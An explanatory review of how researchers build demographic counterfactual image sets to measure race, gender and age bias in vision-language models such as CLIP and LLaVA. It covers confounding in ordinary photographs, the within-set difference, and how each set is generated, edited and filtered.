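# Demographic counterfactual images of people as a test of social bias in vision-language models

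## Why hold the scene fixed and change only the person

A demographic counterfactual set is a group of images meant to share a scene, pose and framing, and to differ only in the perceived race, gender or age of the person. Researchers use these sets to look for social bias in vision-language models, which are AI systems that process images and text together. They give a model each image with the same prompt and compare the results. A perceived attribute is what a viewer or model infers from the image, not a claim about the person's identity. In many sets, an image generator created the person, so there is no real identity to describe.

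In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used four versions of an image of a person wearing medical scrubs in a hospital, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They asked each model whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. Because scrubs fit either job, they would count responses as unbiased if the model declined to choose, or if it used some other cue in the picture and gave the same mix of answers for all four people. The four openly available models they tested, all from 2023, tended to call the men doctors and the women nurses. One scene is weak evidence, but the gap between men and women was statistically significant for every model across 20 ambiguous workplace scenes.

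### How a model processes a picture

The experiments in this field use two types of model. A contrastive model scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one neural network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The two lists have the same length, so they are points in one shared space. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Each training batch of N true pairs also yields N² − N false pairings, and training raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers those of the false ones. CLIP does not generate text, but a user who wants pictures of doctors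 can give it the phrase "a photo of a doctor" and sort a collection by score.

A generative vision-language model takes an image and a prompt and writes text. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design, as used in the open model LLaVA. An image network first converts each patch of the picture into a vector, and a small connecting network then resizes those vectors to fit a language model. These "visual tokens" join the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence, and the language model's layers update every token in turn. The vector the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state.

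Kim and colleagues compared visual tokens with the model's vocabulary and found mostly irrelevant matches at the first layer, with cosine similarities of around 0.1. By the last layer, patches on a photograph of a cat matched "tail" and "belly". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaVA the information about an object sits mostly in the tokens at that object's position. A researcher studying how a model represents a person can therefore start with the tokens at that person's position.

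### Why ordinary photographs mislead

Comparing a model's average answers about photographs of men and of women is an unreliable test for bias, because men and women tend to be photographed in different scenes. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that in one collection with activity labels, the cook was a man in only 33% of the cooking images. A model trained on that collection exaggerated the imbalance and put a man in the role 16% of the time. If women appear in kitchens more often, a model that responds to kitchens will produce a difference between women and men even if it ignores the person, a problem statisticians call confounding.

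Scenes other than kitchens also correlate with the gender of the people in them. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) covered the person in each photograph with a solid rectangle and trained a classifier to predict the gender label from the rest of the image. On COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, the classifier correctly ranked a random pair of images, one from each gender group, 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler classifier that received only the average red, green and blue of the full picture still reached 58.0%. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women appear close up.

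These differences affect models' outputs. In *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022) recorded the probability that a model assigned to the word "shopping" for each of several photographs of people shopping. The probability varied more among photographs of people of the same gender than between photographs of women and men.

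Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested how much this distorts published measurements. They used four standard collections of real photographs with gender labels (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE). A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the gender label correctly 71% to 81% of the time, even though they had balanced the numbers of men and women. They then shifted the hue, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects or blurred the background, leaving the people in the pictures unaltered. Human viewers of the most heavily altered versions still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. If the bias scores reflected gender alone, these alterations should barely have changed them.

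Small edits to the objects or background changed the gender bias scores considerably. For generative models, the score was the share of "yes" answers about men minus the share about women, over questions such as whether the person is selfish or could be a teacher. For contrastive models, it was how far the top 1,000 images for a neutral phrase departed from an even split between men and women. Weakly blurring the background shifted scores by up to 175% in generative models and 43% in contrastive models such as CLIP, while masking 10% of the objects shifted them by up to about 49% and 22%. Brightness is barely correlated with gender in three of the four collections, and changing it never shifted a generative model's score by as much as 10%.

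The 175% is a relative increase in a small gap. mPLUG-Owl3 said "yes" 0.92 percentage points more often about women than about men with the original backgrounds, and 2.53 points more often with blurred ones. The original backgrounds may have been masking a difference in how the model treats men and women, or the blur may have made the person more prominent and the model reacted to that. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. All the generative models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Still, these benchmarks typically measure small gaps, and researchers use them to rank models. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model treats women and men alike.

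Nobody can label and balance every colour, object and background, so collecting better photographs will not solve this. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score along with how much it changes under such alterations. They are also wary of generated images, because image generators produce stereotypes of their own.

### From matched résumés to matched pictures

The alternative is to compare versions of the same photograph rather than different photographs. Social scientists have long run similar experiments with text. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, starts from a hiring experiment in which faculty members received identical résumés for a lab manager's job, some from "John" and some from "Jennifer", and favoured John. Language researchers applied the idea to minimal pairs, texts that differ only in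 a name or a word such as "he" or "she". For pictures, Dora Zhao and colleagues searched existing photographs in 2021 for similar scenes with lighter- and darker-skinned people, but the matches were loose. The CounterBias method, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces "woman" with "man" in the caption and slightly alters the image's pixels until the model predicts "man" for the person in the picture. It then hides the activity word and compares the model's predictions before and after the swap. For one model, ALBEF, the swap changed the predicted probability of the activity by about 10.6% on average. Zhang and colleagues avoided the image editors of the day because those tended to alter the background as well, but a human looking at the altered picture would presumably still see a woman. Text-to-image generators soon made visible swaps practical. Howard, Madasu and colleagues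 (2023), in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples*, generated whole sets, such as one construction worker across combinations of race and gender. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, returned to real photographs and edited only the face.

### The within-set difference

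All of these designs lead to the same calculation. Let f be any number that a researcher can get from a model for one image: the probability of an answer, a salary in dollars, a match score. For two perceived attributes a and b and a scene s, the within-set difference is

d(s) = f(image of person with attribute a, scene s) − f(image of person with attribute b, scene s)

and the summary result is the average of d(s) over all the scenes. The same subtraction works on hidden states, where d(s) is a vector instead of a single number.

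As an example with invented numbers, suppose f is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the person is well paid.

| Scene | Man | Woman | d(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Office | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Park | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The average within-set difference is 0.12 / 3 = 0.04. If the same model scored an ordinary photo collection in which 60% of the women are in kitchens and 20% in offices, 20% of the men are in kitchens and 60% in offices, and the rest of both groups are in parks, the average would be 0.58 for the men and 0.388 for the women. That gap of 0.192 is nearly five times the within-set difference, and most of it comes from the men and women appearing in different settings.

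The larger number measures how the groups fare given where they usually appear, while the within-set difference isolates the response to the person. The larger number still matters, because women will get the lower ratings if people send the model photographs like these. It is also useful to look at each scene separately, because opposite differences cancel out in an average. If the model had rated the woman 0.08 higher in the kitchen, the man 0.08 higher in the office and the two equally in the park, the average difference would have been zero, even though the model treated them differently in two of the three scenes.

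The comparison assumes that nothing else changed between the versions. If the image generator also replaced the man's suit with a cardigan when it drew the woman in the office scene, and the cardigan alone lowers the model's answer by 0.05, then only 0.03 of the 0.08 difference is a response to the woman, and the true average is about 0.023, not 0.04. Using more scenes will average out accidental changes, such as a lamp that moves in one picture, but not consistent ones, such as the generator putting women in cardigans every time.

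Fraser and Kiritchenko admit that small differences remain in their sets, and argue that if such trifles increase a model's bias, that is a problem too. That is fair as a complaint about the model. It does not rescue the measurement, because a model that reacts to cardigans has a different fault from one that reacts to women. (Whether race is even the sort of thing that can vary by itself is a harder question, and a separate one.)

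### Recognising, mentioning and judging

Even a clean difference within a set may show only that the model recognises the attribute, which is not in itself bias. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used one kitchen in four conditions: empty, with a man, with a woman and with both. For each patch of the image, they checked whether the hidden state was closer to male words or to female words. In the empty kitchen, the difference was close to zero. Patches on the man were closer to male words and patches on the woman were closer to female words, even when both people were present. A model needs this ability to describe a photograph usefully to a blind user.

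A model may also mention the attribute. When Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions and stories, the models often used words such as "Black" and "African-American" for the Black subjects but did not call the white subjects white. This is an asymmetry, but the right behaviour is less obvious. Fraser and Kiritchenko point out that some people criticise ignoring race altogether, and that a story about a Black character might reasonably include discrimination. But the models also tended to give Black characters a poor childhood to overcome.

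A model's failure to mention gender is little evidence for or against bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, and three of the four models described them in gender-neutral terms nearly every time. But when asked to guess the gender, all four models called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the pictures.

The concern is that a model may judge a person differently because of a demographic attribute. Chen and colleagues showed five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of images that came from one photograph and differed only in the face. The models favoured the male versions when asked who appeared to earn more, and the female versions when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. The clothes, room and occupation were identical in each pair. Even if the models chose men because men earn more on average,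 a system that screened job applicants on that basis would be discriminating. A stronger objection is that the prompt allowed only "A" or "B". Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to choose.

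## How the image sets are made

Using the within-set difference to measure bias assumes that only the person changed, so its value depends on how researchers made the versions. The four main methods are generating all the versions together from prompts that differ by a few words, moving through a face generator's latent space, painting new people into a finished scene, and giving an editing model a real photograph and a written instruction. None of these methods keeps everything except the person constant. The controls range from leaving the original pixels untouched to only telling the editing model not to change anything else.

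### Generating all the versions together

SocialCounterfactuals, a set of about 171,000 images, began as a list of captions. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, wrote every caption from one template:

prefix + attribute + attribute + subject

The prefix "A photo of an", the attributes "Asian" and "female" and the subject "doctor" give "A photo of an Asian female doctor". There were 4 prefixes, 260 occupations and three lists of attributes: six races (White, Black, Indian, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino), two genders, and five physical characteristics (skinny, obese, young, old and tattooed). Each caption takes its two attributes from two different lists, so there are 6 × 2 = 12 combinations of race and gender, 5 × 2 = 10 of physical characteristic and gender, and 5 × 6 = 30 of physical characteristic and race. That makes 52 combinations, and

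4 × 260 × 52 = 54,080 captions.

Captions that share a prefix, an occupation and a pair of lists form one set, so a set has 12, 10 or 30 members.

Giving these captions to an image generator one at a time would produce a different office for each doctor. The generator here was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network uses the noisy image and the prompt to predict which part of the image is noise, and the program removes some of it until a picture remains. Starting every version from the same noise does not reliably keep the scene the same. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) kept the noise from a picture of a lemon cake and changed the type of cake in the prompt, and the new cake had a completely different structure.

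Their solution works on the part of the network where the prompt influences the picture, which is called cross-attention. For each location i in the image and each word j in the prompt, the network computes a weight M_ij. The full grid of weights is

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q holds one vector for each image location, K holds one vector for each word, and d is the length of those vectors. The softmax makes the weights for each location positive and makes them add up to 1. The network then updates each location using the weighted average MV, where V holds a second vector for each word. In a picture of a bear and a bird, locations on the bear give most of their weight to "bear". Roughly speaking, M controls where each word acts, and V controls what it contributes.

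Hertz and colleagues built Prompt-to-Prompt on this. The method generates two images side by side from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the edited prompt. At each early step, it replaces the second image's M with the first image's M but keeps the second prompt's V. If the edit replaces "male" with "female", the locations that drew on "male" now draw on "female", and the locations on the wall draw on the same words as before. After a cut-off step, the second image uses its own M.

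The cut-off matters because the generator sets the composition in the early steps, so sharing weights only at the start preserves the layout while letting the details change to match the new word. Hertz and colleagues varied the shared portion from none of the steps to all of them. Without sharing, nothing guaranteed that any of the original picture would survive. When they shared weights at every step, the layout could override the prompt, and changing "bicycle" to "car" still produced a bicycle.

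No single cut-off suits every edit. Changing a person's skin colour should need little freedom, but changing a skinny person into an obese one alters the outline of the body. Howard and colleagues therefore borrowed a recipe from *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), which introduced an image editor that follows written instructions. They made 100 attempts at each set and drew the shared fraction of steps, p, at random from U(0.1, 0.9), meaning that every value between 0.1 and 0.9 was equally likely. If a generator takes 50 steps, p = 0.1 shares the first 5 and p = 0.9 shares the first 45. They also extended the method from pairs to whole sets, so that all 12 versions of a construction worker, for example, come out of one batch. The total was

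54,080 × 100 = 5,408,000 images,

and automatic filters then discarded about 97% of them.

It is unclear which attention weights the versions of an image share. Howard and colleagues describe their method as cross-attention control, but they extended the image-pair version from *InstructPix2Pix*, whose appendix describes sharing self-attention weights instead. Self-attention weights determine how much each location in the image draws on other locations, rather than on words in the prompt. Either way, the versions share a layout, but the generator produces every pixel again for each one, including the background and clothing.

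SocialCounterfactuals covers race and gender well, but age poorly. Its captions describe age only as "young" or "old", and because each caption has two attributes, no set varies race, gender and age together. The method also cannot vary attributes that the image generator cannot depict. Howard and colleagues tried six religious labels, but Stable Diffusion produced nearly identical people for "Christian", "Atheist" and "Agnostic", and mostly used race to distinguish the others. They dropped religion, along with 63 personality traits that Stable Diffusion also depicted poorly.

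Fraser and Kiritchenko manually generated the images in PAIRS, the set that includes the people in hospital scrubs, using the commercial image generator Midjourney between May and August 2023. They first asked for a neutral picture, such as "a photo portrait of a person cooking dinner". Once they had an acceptable one, they applied Midjourney's "variation" command with a prompt that named a Black woman instead of a person, and repeated this until they had all four matching versions. They then checked every set by eye.

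PAIRS has 50 scenes and so 200 images. Besides the 20 workplace scenes, there are 20 everyday ones, such as riding a bus or pushing a stroller, and 10 in which the person could be doing something innocent or criminal. Someone in a ski mask might be a skier or a robber, and someone opening a window might be the homeowner or a burglar. Age does not vary. The images cost $120 in subscription fees, but the labour involved limits the method to small sets. With only 10 crime-related scenes, one odd picture can noticeably shift an average.

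### Moving through a face generator

The second method is older and works only on faces. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The trained generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a face. Nearby vectors usually give similar faces, so shifting a vector slightly in the right direction might make the face look older and change little else.

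Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe how to find such directions in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They generated many faces at random and asked people to rate each one for attributes such as age, skin tone, hair length and gender. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. The model splits the space with a flat boundary, for instance between faces rated male and faces rated female, and the predicted attribute changes fastest in the direction perpendicular to this boundary. To make a row of faces, they started from a point on the boundary and took evenly spaced steps to either side. With two attributes they made a grid, such as five hair lengths by five skin tones.

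These directions can overlap. Suppose that g is the direction for gender and h is the direction for hair length, that both have length 1, and that their dot product g · h is 0.4. Moving 2 units along g then also moves the face 0.8 units along h, so every face that becomes more feminine also gets longer hair. The usual remedy is to subtract the overlap and move along

v = g − (g · h)h

instead. Since v · h = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the predicted hair length stays the same. Balakrishnan and colleagues made their directions orthogonal for this reason. But the correction holds only for the attributes that someone thought to rate, and only as far as a linear model describes what the generator does. They therefore had people rate the finished faces as well.

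Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used this approach to build an image set for testing face recognition systems. They used EG3D, a generator that represents the face in three dimensions. They sampled 100,000 faces, labelled them for race and gender with a public classifier, and fitted one boundary for gender and one for each of three racial groups (Black, White and East Asian). They then moved each random starting face, or "seed", along the directions defined by these boundaries to produce six "prototypes", one for each combination of race and gender. They started with 1,000 seeds and kept 100.

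Using a classifier is a weakness. Balakrishnan had earlier avoided classifier labels where possible, because any correlation the classifier had learned would carry over into the directions. For example, if a classifier relies on long hair to recognise women, the "gender" direction will include hair. Liang and colleagues collected nine human ratings per attribute for each image, covering skin type, gender, expression, age and how fake the face looked, but not hair length.

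They also varied four other things, with a different tool for each kind of change:

- Pose is a setting of EG3D itself, so they could turn the head by exactly 15 or 30 degrees.
- For lighting, a separate network relit the finished face from above, below, left or right.
- For age and expression, they went back to the latent space. They moved from the prototype until a model's age score reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, or its expression score reached 0.9, and then placed evenly spaced faces on both sides of the prototype.

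The last step was to replace everything except the head with white. This removes differences in background and clothing, but it also means nobody can use these images to ask a model whether a person in scrubs is a doctor.

Liang and colleagues used 17 images per prototype. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used a larger version to study CLIP and gave the set its name, CausalFace. Each prototype in their version has 30 images: the original, 9 more for age, 9 for smiling, 7 for lighting and 4 for pose. The total is

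100 seeds × 6 prototypes × 30 images = 18,000 images.

CausalFace makes its additional images by changing the age, smile, lighting or pose of a prototype, one at a time. It can therefore be used to test how a model responds to an older face or a smiling one, but it has no images of an older face with an added smile. Covering every combination would take 10 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 4,000 images per prototype. CausalFace does combine age with race and gender, unlike SocialCounterfactuals. Hausladen and colleagues also found small, unintended differences in brightness between the prototypes.

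### Putting different people into one scene

The most direct way to keep a background fixed is to leave its pixels unchanged, as inpainting does. A researcher masks a region of the picture, and a generator fills that region to match a prompt and the surroundings.

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024) automated every step in *They're All Doctors*. A language model, LLaMA 70B, wrote captions for about 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup", and a program removed any words for gender or race. A fast image generator drew three base pictures for each caption, with varied people and camera styles. Another network made a mask from the person's hair, face, arms and legs, and an inpainting model filled the mask with a new person, using randomly chosen descriptions of age, gender, skin colour, nationality, body type and hair. About 8,300 captions, with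 three base pictures per caption and four new people per picture, produced roughly 100,000 images.

The mask doesn't cover clothing. Abdel Magid and colleagues reason that a doctor's coat and surroundings identify the person as a doctor, so both should stay. They concede that clothes and pose can also suggest gender or race. If the base picture showed a woman in a blouse, the inpainted man will wear the blouse. Inpainting replaces everything under the mask, so the new person may have a different expression.

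The images were meant for retraining CLIP so that it would give similar embeddings to different people doing the same job. Random descriptions suit that purpose but are less suitable for measuring bias, because two versions may differ in age, skin colour and hair all at once, and any of these could cause a difference in a model's output.

GenSynth is closer to a test set. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) made it from 11,541 COCO photographs that each contain one person with a known gender label. They cut out the rectangle around the person, edited it without a mask in InstructPix2Pix using an instruction such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back into the photograph. Everything outside the rectangle is therefore unchanged, but the editor could alter the clothes, the pose and the background inside it. They had also tried editing whole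 photographs, but the results contained too much invented content.

GenSynth has 7,946 images, one male and one female version of each of 3,973 photographs. Each original photograph was edited 16 times and kept only if at least one male and one female version passed an automatic filter. Both versions are edits, even the one that matches the gender of the person in the original. This is a sensible precaution, because if only the female versions were edited, a model might respond to traces of editing instead of gender. The set does not vary race or age.

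Smith and colleagues also tried a simpler method, pasting a random face of the target gender over the original one. CLIP classified the gender as intended in only 67.9% of the edited pictures, compared with 93.6% of the original photographs. The faces may have fitted badly, or the hair and body may still have suggested the original gender.

Newer editors can add a person to an empty scene without a mask or a rectangle. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the apparent race of a person in a photograph affects a model's guess about where the photo was taken. They chose 329 real photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and left out any with a person in the foreground. They then gave the editor FLUX.2-klein each photograph with a picture of a face and a prompt to add this person and preserve the background. Each photograph has 28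 edited versions, one for each combination of seven racial categories, two genders and two clothing conditions. The prompt either does not mention clothes or asks for clothes associated with the racial group. With the originals, there are 329 × 29 = 9,541 images.

The editor did not fully preserve the backgrounds. Niccoli and colleagues compared each edited image with its original, excluding the area the new person covered. On a structural similarity scale where identical images score 1, the backgrounds averaged 0.677. The peak signal-to-noise ratio averaged 20.17 decibels, which means a typical error of about a tenth of the full brightness range at each pixel. The buildings and trees mostly remain, but a model that guesses locations could plausibly use the details that changed. A separate masking experiment by Niccoli and colleagues indicated that these changes do not fully explain their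 results. GenSynth's cut-and-paste method avoids such changes outside the rectangle.

### Editing real photographs by instruction

The editor in GenSynth is indirectly connected to the first route through its training data. *InstructPix2Pix* used a language model to write an editing instruction and a new caption for each existing caption. Stable Diffusion then generated images for the old and new captions with shared attention weights, and the editor was trained on the resulting pairs. It may have learned to make small changes to the background along with the requested edit.

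*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used the same editor on photographs of real faces. It describes 720 pairs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 632 from LFW, another face collection. The selection is balanced across groups, so that women with blond hair, for example, are as common as women without it. Human annotators judged whether each edit had changed the intended attribute and no others.

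FOCUS applies a much more recent editor to whole scenes. Chen and colleagues picked eight real photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They gave each photograph to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro, ten times, with one prompt in which only the name of the target group changed. The groups combine five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern) with two genders, so

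6 occupations × 8 photographs × 10 groups = 480 images.

The original photographs are not part of the set, so every version that a model receives has been through the editor.

Most of the prompt lists what the editor must leave unchanged: the background, camera angle, body and posture, clothes, facial expression, approximate age, lighting and style of the photograph. The editor may change the skin and facial features, and may adjust hair and accessories if the new face would otherwise look wrong. The prompt also rules out exaggerated or stereotypical features.

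No mask enforces these requests, but the editor seems to have followed them fairly well. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the average change was 0.141 inside the face area and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were well localised but the background still changed. A researcher could keep the background unchanged by pasting the edited face back into the original photograph, as Smith and colleagues did with whole people, but this might leave visible seams.

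FOCUS edits only the face, so build, posture and clothes remain those of the person in the original photograph, and people read gender from these too. A woman's face on a man's body may look slightly wrong, and a model may treat her differently from a woman whose body matches her face. GenSynth avoids this mismatch by changing the whole person, but that may change the clothes too. The choice of method depends on whether the researcher wants to measure a model's response to a face or to everything that makes someone look like a man or a woman.

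### Keeping the person and changing the setting

Changing the person in the image does not work for religion, because most people's faces do not reveal it. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) instead keeps the person the same and changes the place, so that a model receives images of the same woman in a church, a mosque and a synagogue. Howard had previously led the work on SocialCounterfactuals, and Fraser the work on PAIRS.

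Howard and colleagues first generated the people. Four opening phrases, six races, two genders and three age groups gave 144 prompts, and 50 images per prompt gave 7,200 people. A program removed the background from each image. The settings are real photographs from existing collections, because image generators had proved unreliable at drawing them, and one had put Christian crosses on mosques. They then joined a person and a setting side by side into one wide image and gave it to an image-editing model, FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, with the instruction "Put the person in the scene". They repeated this with one photograph of each kind of setting.

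The final collection has 59,827 images in 10,331 sets:

| Type of setting | Versions per set | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of worship | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Country | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income level of the area | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

Reversing the design, so that the person stays the same and the setting changes, reduces a common problem. The generator tends to draw different clothes for people of different races, but here each person wears the same clothes in every setting. If a headscarf lowers a model's salary estimate by $2,000 in every setting, it doesn't affect the difference between settings. It does affect that difference if it changes the estimate only when the woman is standing in a mosque.

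The uncontrolled differences are now in the backgrounds. Photographs of a mosque and a church differ in light, weather, crowding and building age as well as in religion, and nobody has matched them on any of these. Using many photographs of each will not remove a consistent difference. For example, if the mosques in the source collection are mostly grand tourist sights and the churches are mostly plain, the comparison will mix the effects of religion and wealth.

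### The sets compared

In the table, "fixed" means what the method tries to keep the same within a set.

| Set | Route | What is fixed, and how | What can still change | Size | Race, gender and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | Joint generation | Layout, through shared attention weights | Any detail, including clothes and background | 170,832 images in 13,824 sets | 6 races and 2 genders; age only as "young" or "old" |
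| PAIRS | Joint generation | Scene, through a variation command and selection by eye | Small details throughout | 200 images of 50 scenes | 2 races and 2 genders; no variation in age |
| CausalFace | Latent space | Other facial traits, through the direction of movement; there is no scene | Traits that the direction carries along, and brightness | 18,000 images from 100 seeds | 3 races, 2 genders and 10 steps of age |
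| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Inpainting | Clothes, objects and background, through a mask | Expression, and several attributes at once | About 100,000 images | Random mix of nationality, skin colour, gender and age |
| GenSynth | Cutting out, editing and pasting back | Every pixel outside the person's rectangle | Clothes, pose and nearby background | 7,946 images from 3,973 photographs | 2 genders only |
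| GeoBiaset | Adding a person by instruction | Background, through the prompt | Background details, pose and clothes | 9,541 images, including 329 originals | 7 races and 2 genders; adults only, with no planned comparison by age |
| FOCUS | Editing by instruction | Everything except the face, through the prompt | Hair, accessories and slight changes elsewhere | 480 images from 48 photographs | 5 races and 2 genders; age roughly constant |
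| Cultural Counterfactuals | Reversed design | The person, through reuse of one picture | The whole setting, and the person's size and position | 59,827 images in 10,331 sets | 6 races, 2 genders and 3 age groups, but only between sets |

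## How the sets are filtered and checked

Image generators fail often, so researchers usually make many more images than they need and discard the bad ones. SocialCounterfactuals is the best-documented case because Howard and colleagues published the number of sets that remained after each step. They generated 100 candidate sets for each of 3,120 groups of captions, or 312,000 sets in total. Three automatic filters reduced these to 13,824.

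### The three filters

The first filter uses CLIP's similarity scores. Every image had to score at least 0.2 against its own caption, and every pair of images in a set had to score above 0.2 against each other. A set of 12 has 12 captions and 66 pairs to check, and one failure removes the whole set. The second filter is a classifier that flags not-safe-for-work images.

The third filter tests whether CLIP can detect the intended attributes. For gender, CLIP compares each image with "a male person" and "a female person", and the image passes if the intended phrase scores higher. The tests for race and physical characteristics work the same way, with more phrases. A set is kept if enough of its images pass. Howard and colleagues labelled 100 random sets by hand for each pair of attribute types, then chose thresholds for which the filter's results came close to their own decisions.

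| Attributes varied | Candidate sets | After similarity filter | After safety filter | After attribute filter | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 104,000 | 13,147 | 13,035 | 7,936 | 95,232 |
| Physical characteristic and gender | 104,000 | 7,254 | 7,149 | 5,052 | 50,520 |
| Physical characteristic and race | 104,000 | 958 | 932 | 836 | 25,080 |
| Total | 312,000 | 21,359 | 21,116 | 13,824 | 170,832 |

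The similarity filter removed 87%, 93% and 99% of the sets in the three rows. The 99% is mostly due to those sets being larger, at 30 images each. If each image passes with probability q, independently of the others, a set of n images passes with probability qⁿ. The 12-image sets passed 12.6% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.84. At that rate, 0.6% of 30-image sets would pass, and 0.9% actually did. About 18% of 10-image sets would also pass, but only 7% did, so the generator probably did worse with words like "skinny" and "old" than with race.

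The attribute thresholds vary a lot in strictness:

| Set | Attribute | Images that must pass | Average from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender (12 images) | Gender | 12 | 6 |
| | Race | 9 | 2 |
| Physical characteristic and gender (10 images) | Gender | 10 | 5 |
| | Physical characteristic | 5 | 2 |
| Physical characteristic and race (30 images) | Race | 13 | 5 |
| | Physical characteristic | 8 | 6 |

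The gender thresholds allow no errors, but the last threshold, 8 out of 30, is weak because random guessing would meet it about 24% of the time. The race threshold of 9 out of 12 allows three errors. Each race appears twice in such a set, so CLIP could misclassify both Latino images in every set without any set being removed.

### Does a floor of 0.2 keep the images similar?

A similarity of 0.2 between two images is a very low threshold. CLIP's image embeddings all sit in a narrow part of the space, so even two unrelated photographs would usually pass. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared all pairs among 5,000 COCO photographs and found an average similarity of 0.47. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average on COCO, around 0.3.

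The recipe that Howard and colleagues borrowed from *InstructPix2Pix* originally set the floor between images at 0.75. It also required a directional similarity of at least 0.2. This is the cosine between two changes:

cos(T₂ − T₁, I₂ − I₁)

where T₁ and T₂ are the embeddings of the two captions and I₁ and I₂ are those of the two images. If the caption changes from "male" to "female", the image embedding should move in a corresponding direction. The SocialCounterfactuals filters do not include this test. Any similarity within a set therefore comes mainly from the shared attention weights, and the caption floor presumably accounts for most of the discarded sets.

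A score above the caption floor of 0.2 does not guarantee that an image matches its caption, either. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) used the same floor for pairs of images whose captions differ by one noun, such as a child holding a remote or a toy, and then kept the pair with the highest directional similarity. When annotators saw each image with both captions, they picked the right one for only 73% of the images, and for 67% of those made from the altered caption. A man and a woman are probably easier to tell apart than a remote and a toy, though.

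### Which images fail

Before applying the attribute filter, Howard and colleagues inspected 1,200 images by hand, 100 for each combination of race and gender. They judged 90.8% correct. In 5.2% they could not tell the person's gender, usually because the person was facing away. Another 2.2% did not show the intended woman, 0.8% did not show the intended man, and in 1.0% the subject was out of frame or out of focus.

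Of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women, 12% did not show a woman, compared with 5% for Latino women and 1% to 4% for women in the other four groups. There were no such failures for Middle Eastern men. These failures affect the within-set difference because, when the generator draws a man instead of a Middle Eastern woman, the comparison is between two men. If this happens in 12% of the pairs, a true gender gap of 0.05 will appear as about 0.044, and the model will seem fairer to Middle Eastern women than it is.

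The inspectors found no errors of race, which is a little surprising because their threshold lets CLIP misread the race in three images out of 12. CLIP may be poor at recognising race. But the inspectors evidently knew which group each image was meant to show, and knowing this tends to bias people towards seeing that group.

After the attribute filter, 99% of the images of men and 96% of the images of women were correct, or 97.5% overall. Howard and colleagues do not break this down by race, so it is unclear how far the filter fixed the problem with Middle Eastern women. Each set has 12 images, so if errors occur at random, the chance that a whole set is correct is 0.975¹², or about 74%.

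### What the filters leave out

The filters keep images that the generator already draws well, and only 158 of the 260 occupations remained after filtering. In the images that Howard and colleagues inspected, Stable Diffusion always failed to draw male midwives and male maids, and neither occupation is in the final set. It drew female policemen and handymen successfully, and both occupations remain. The filters have therefore removed some of the most strongly stereotyped jobs. A vision-language model trained on similar web images is likely to be biased about these jobs too, so leaving them out could make the average bias look too small.

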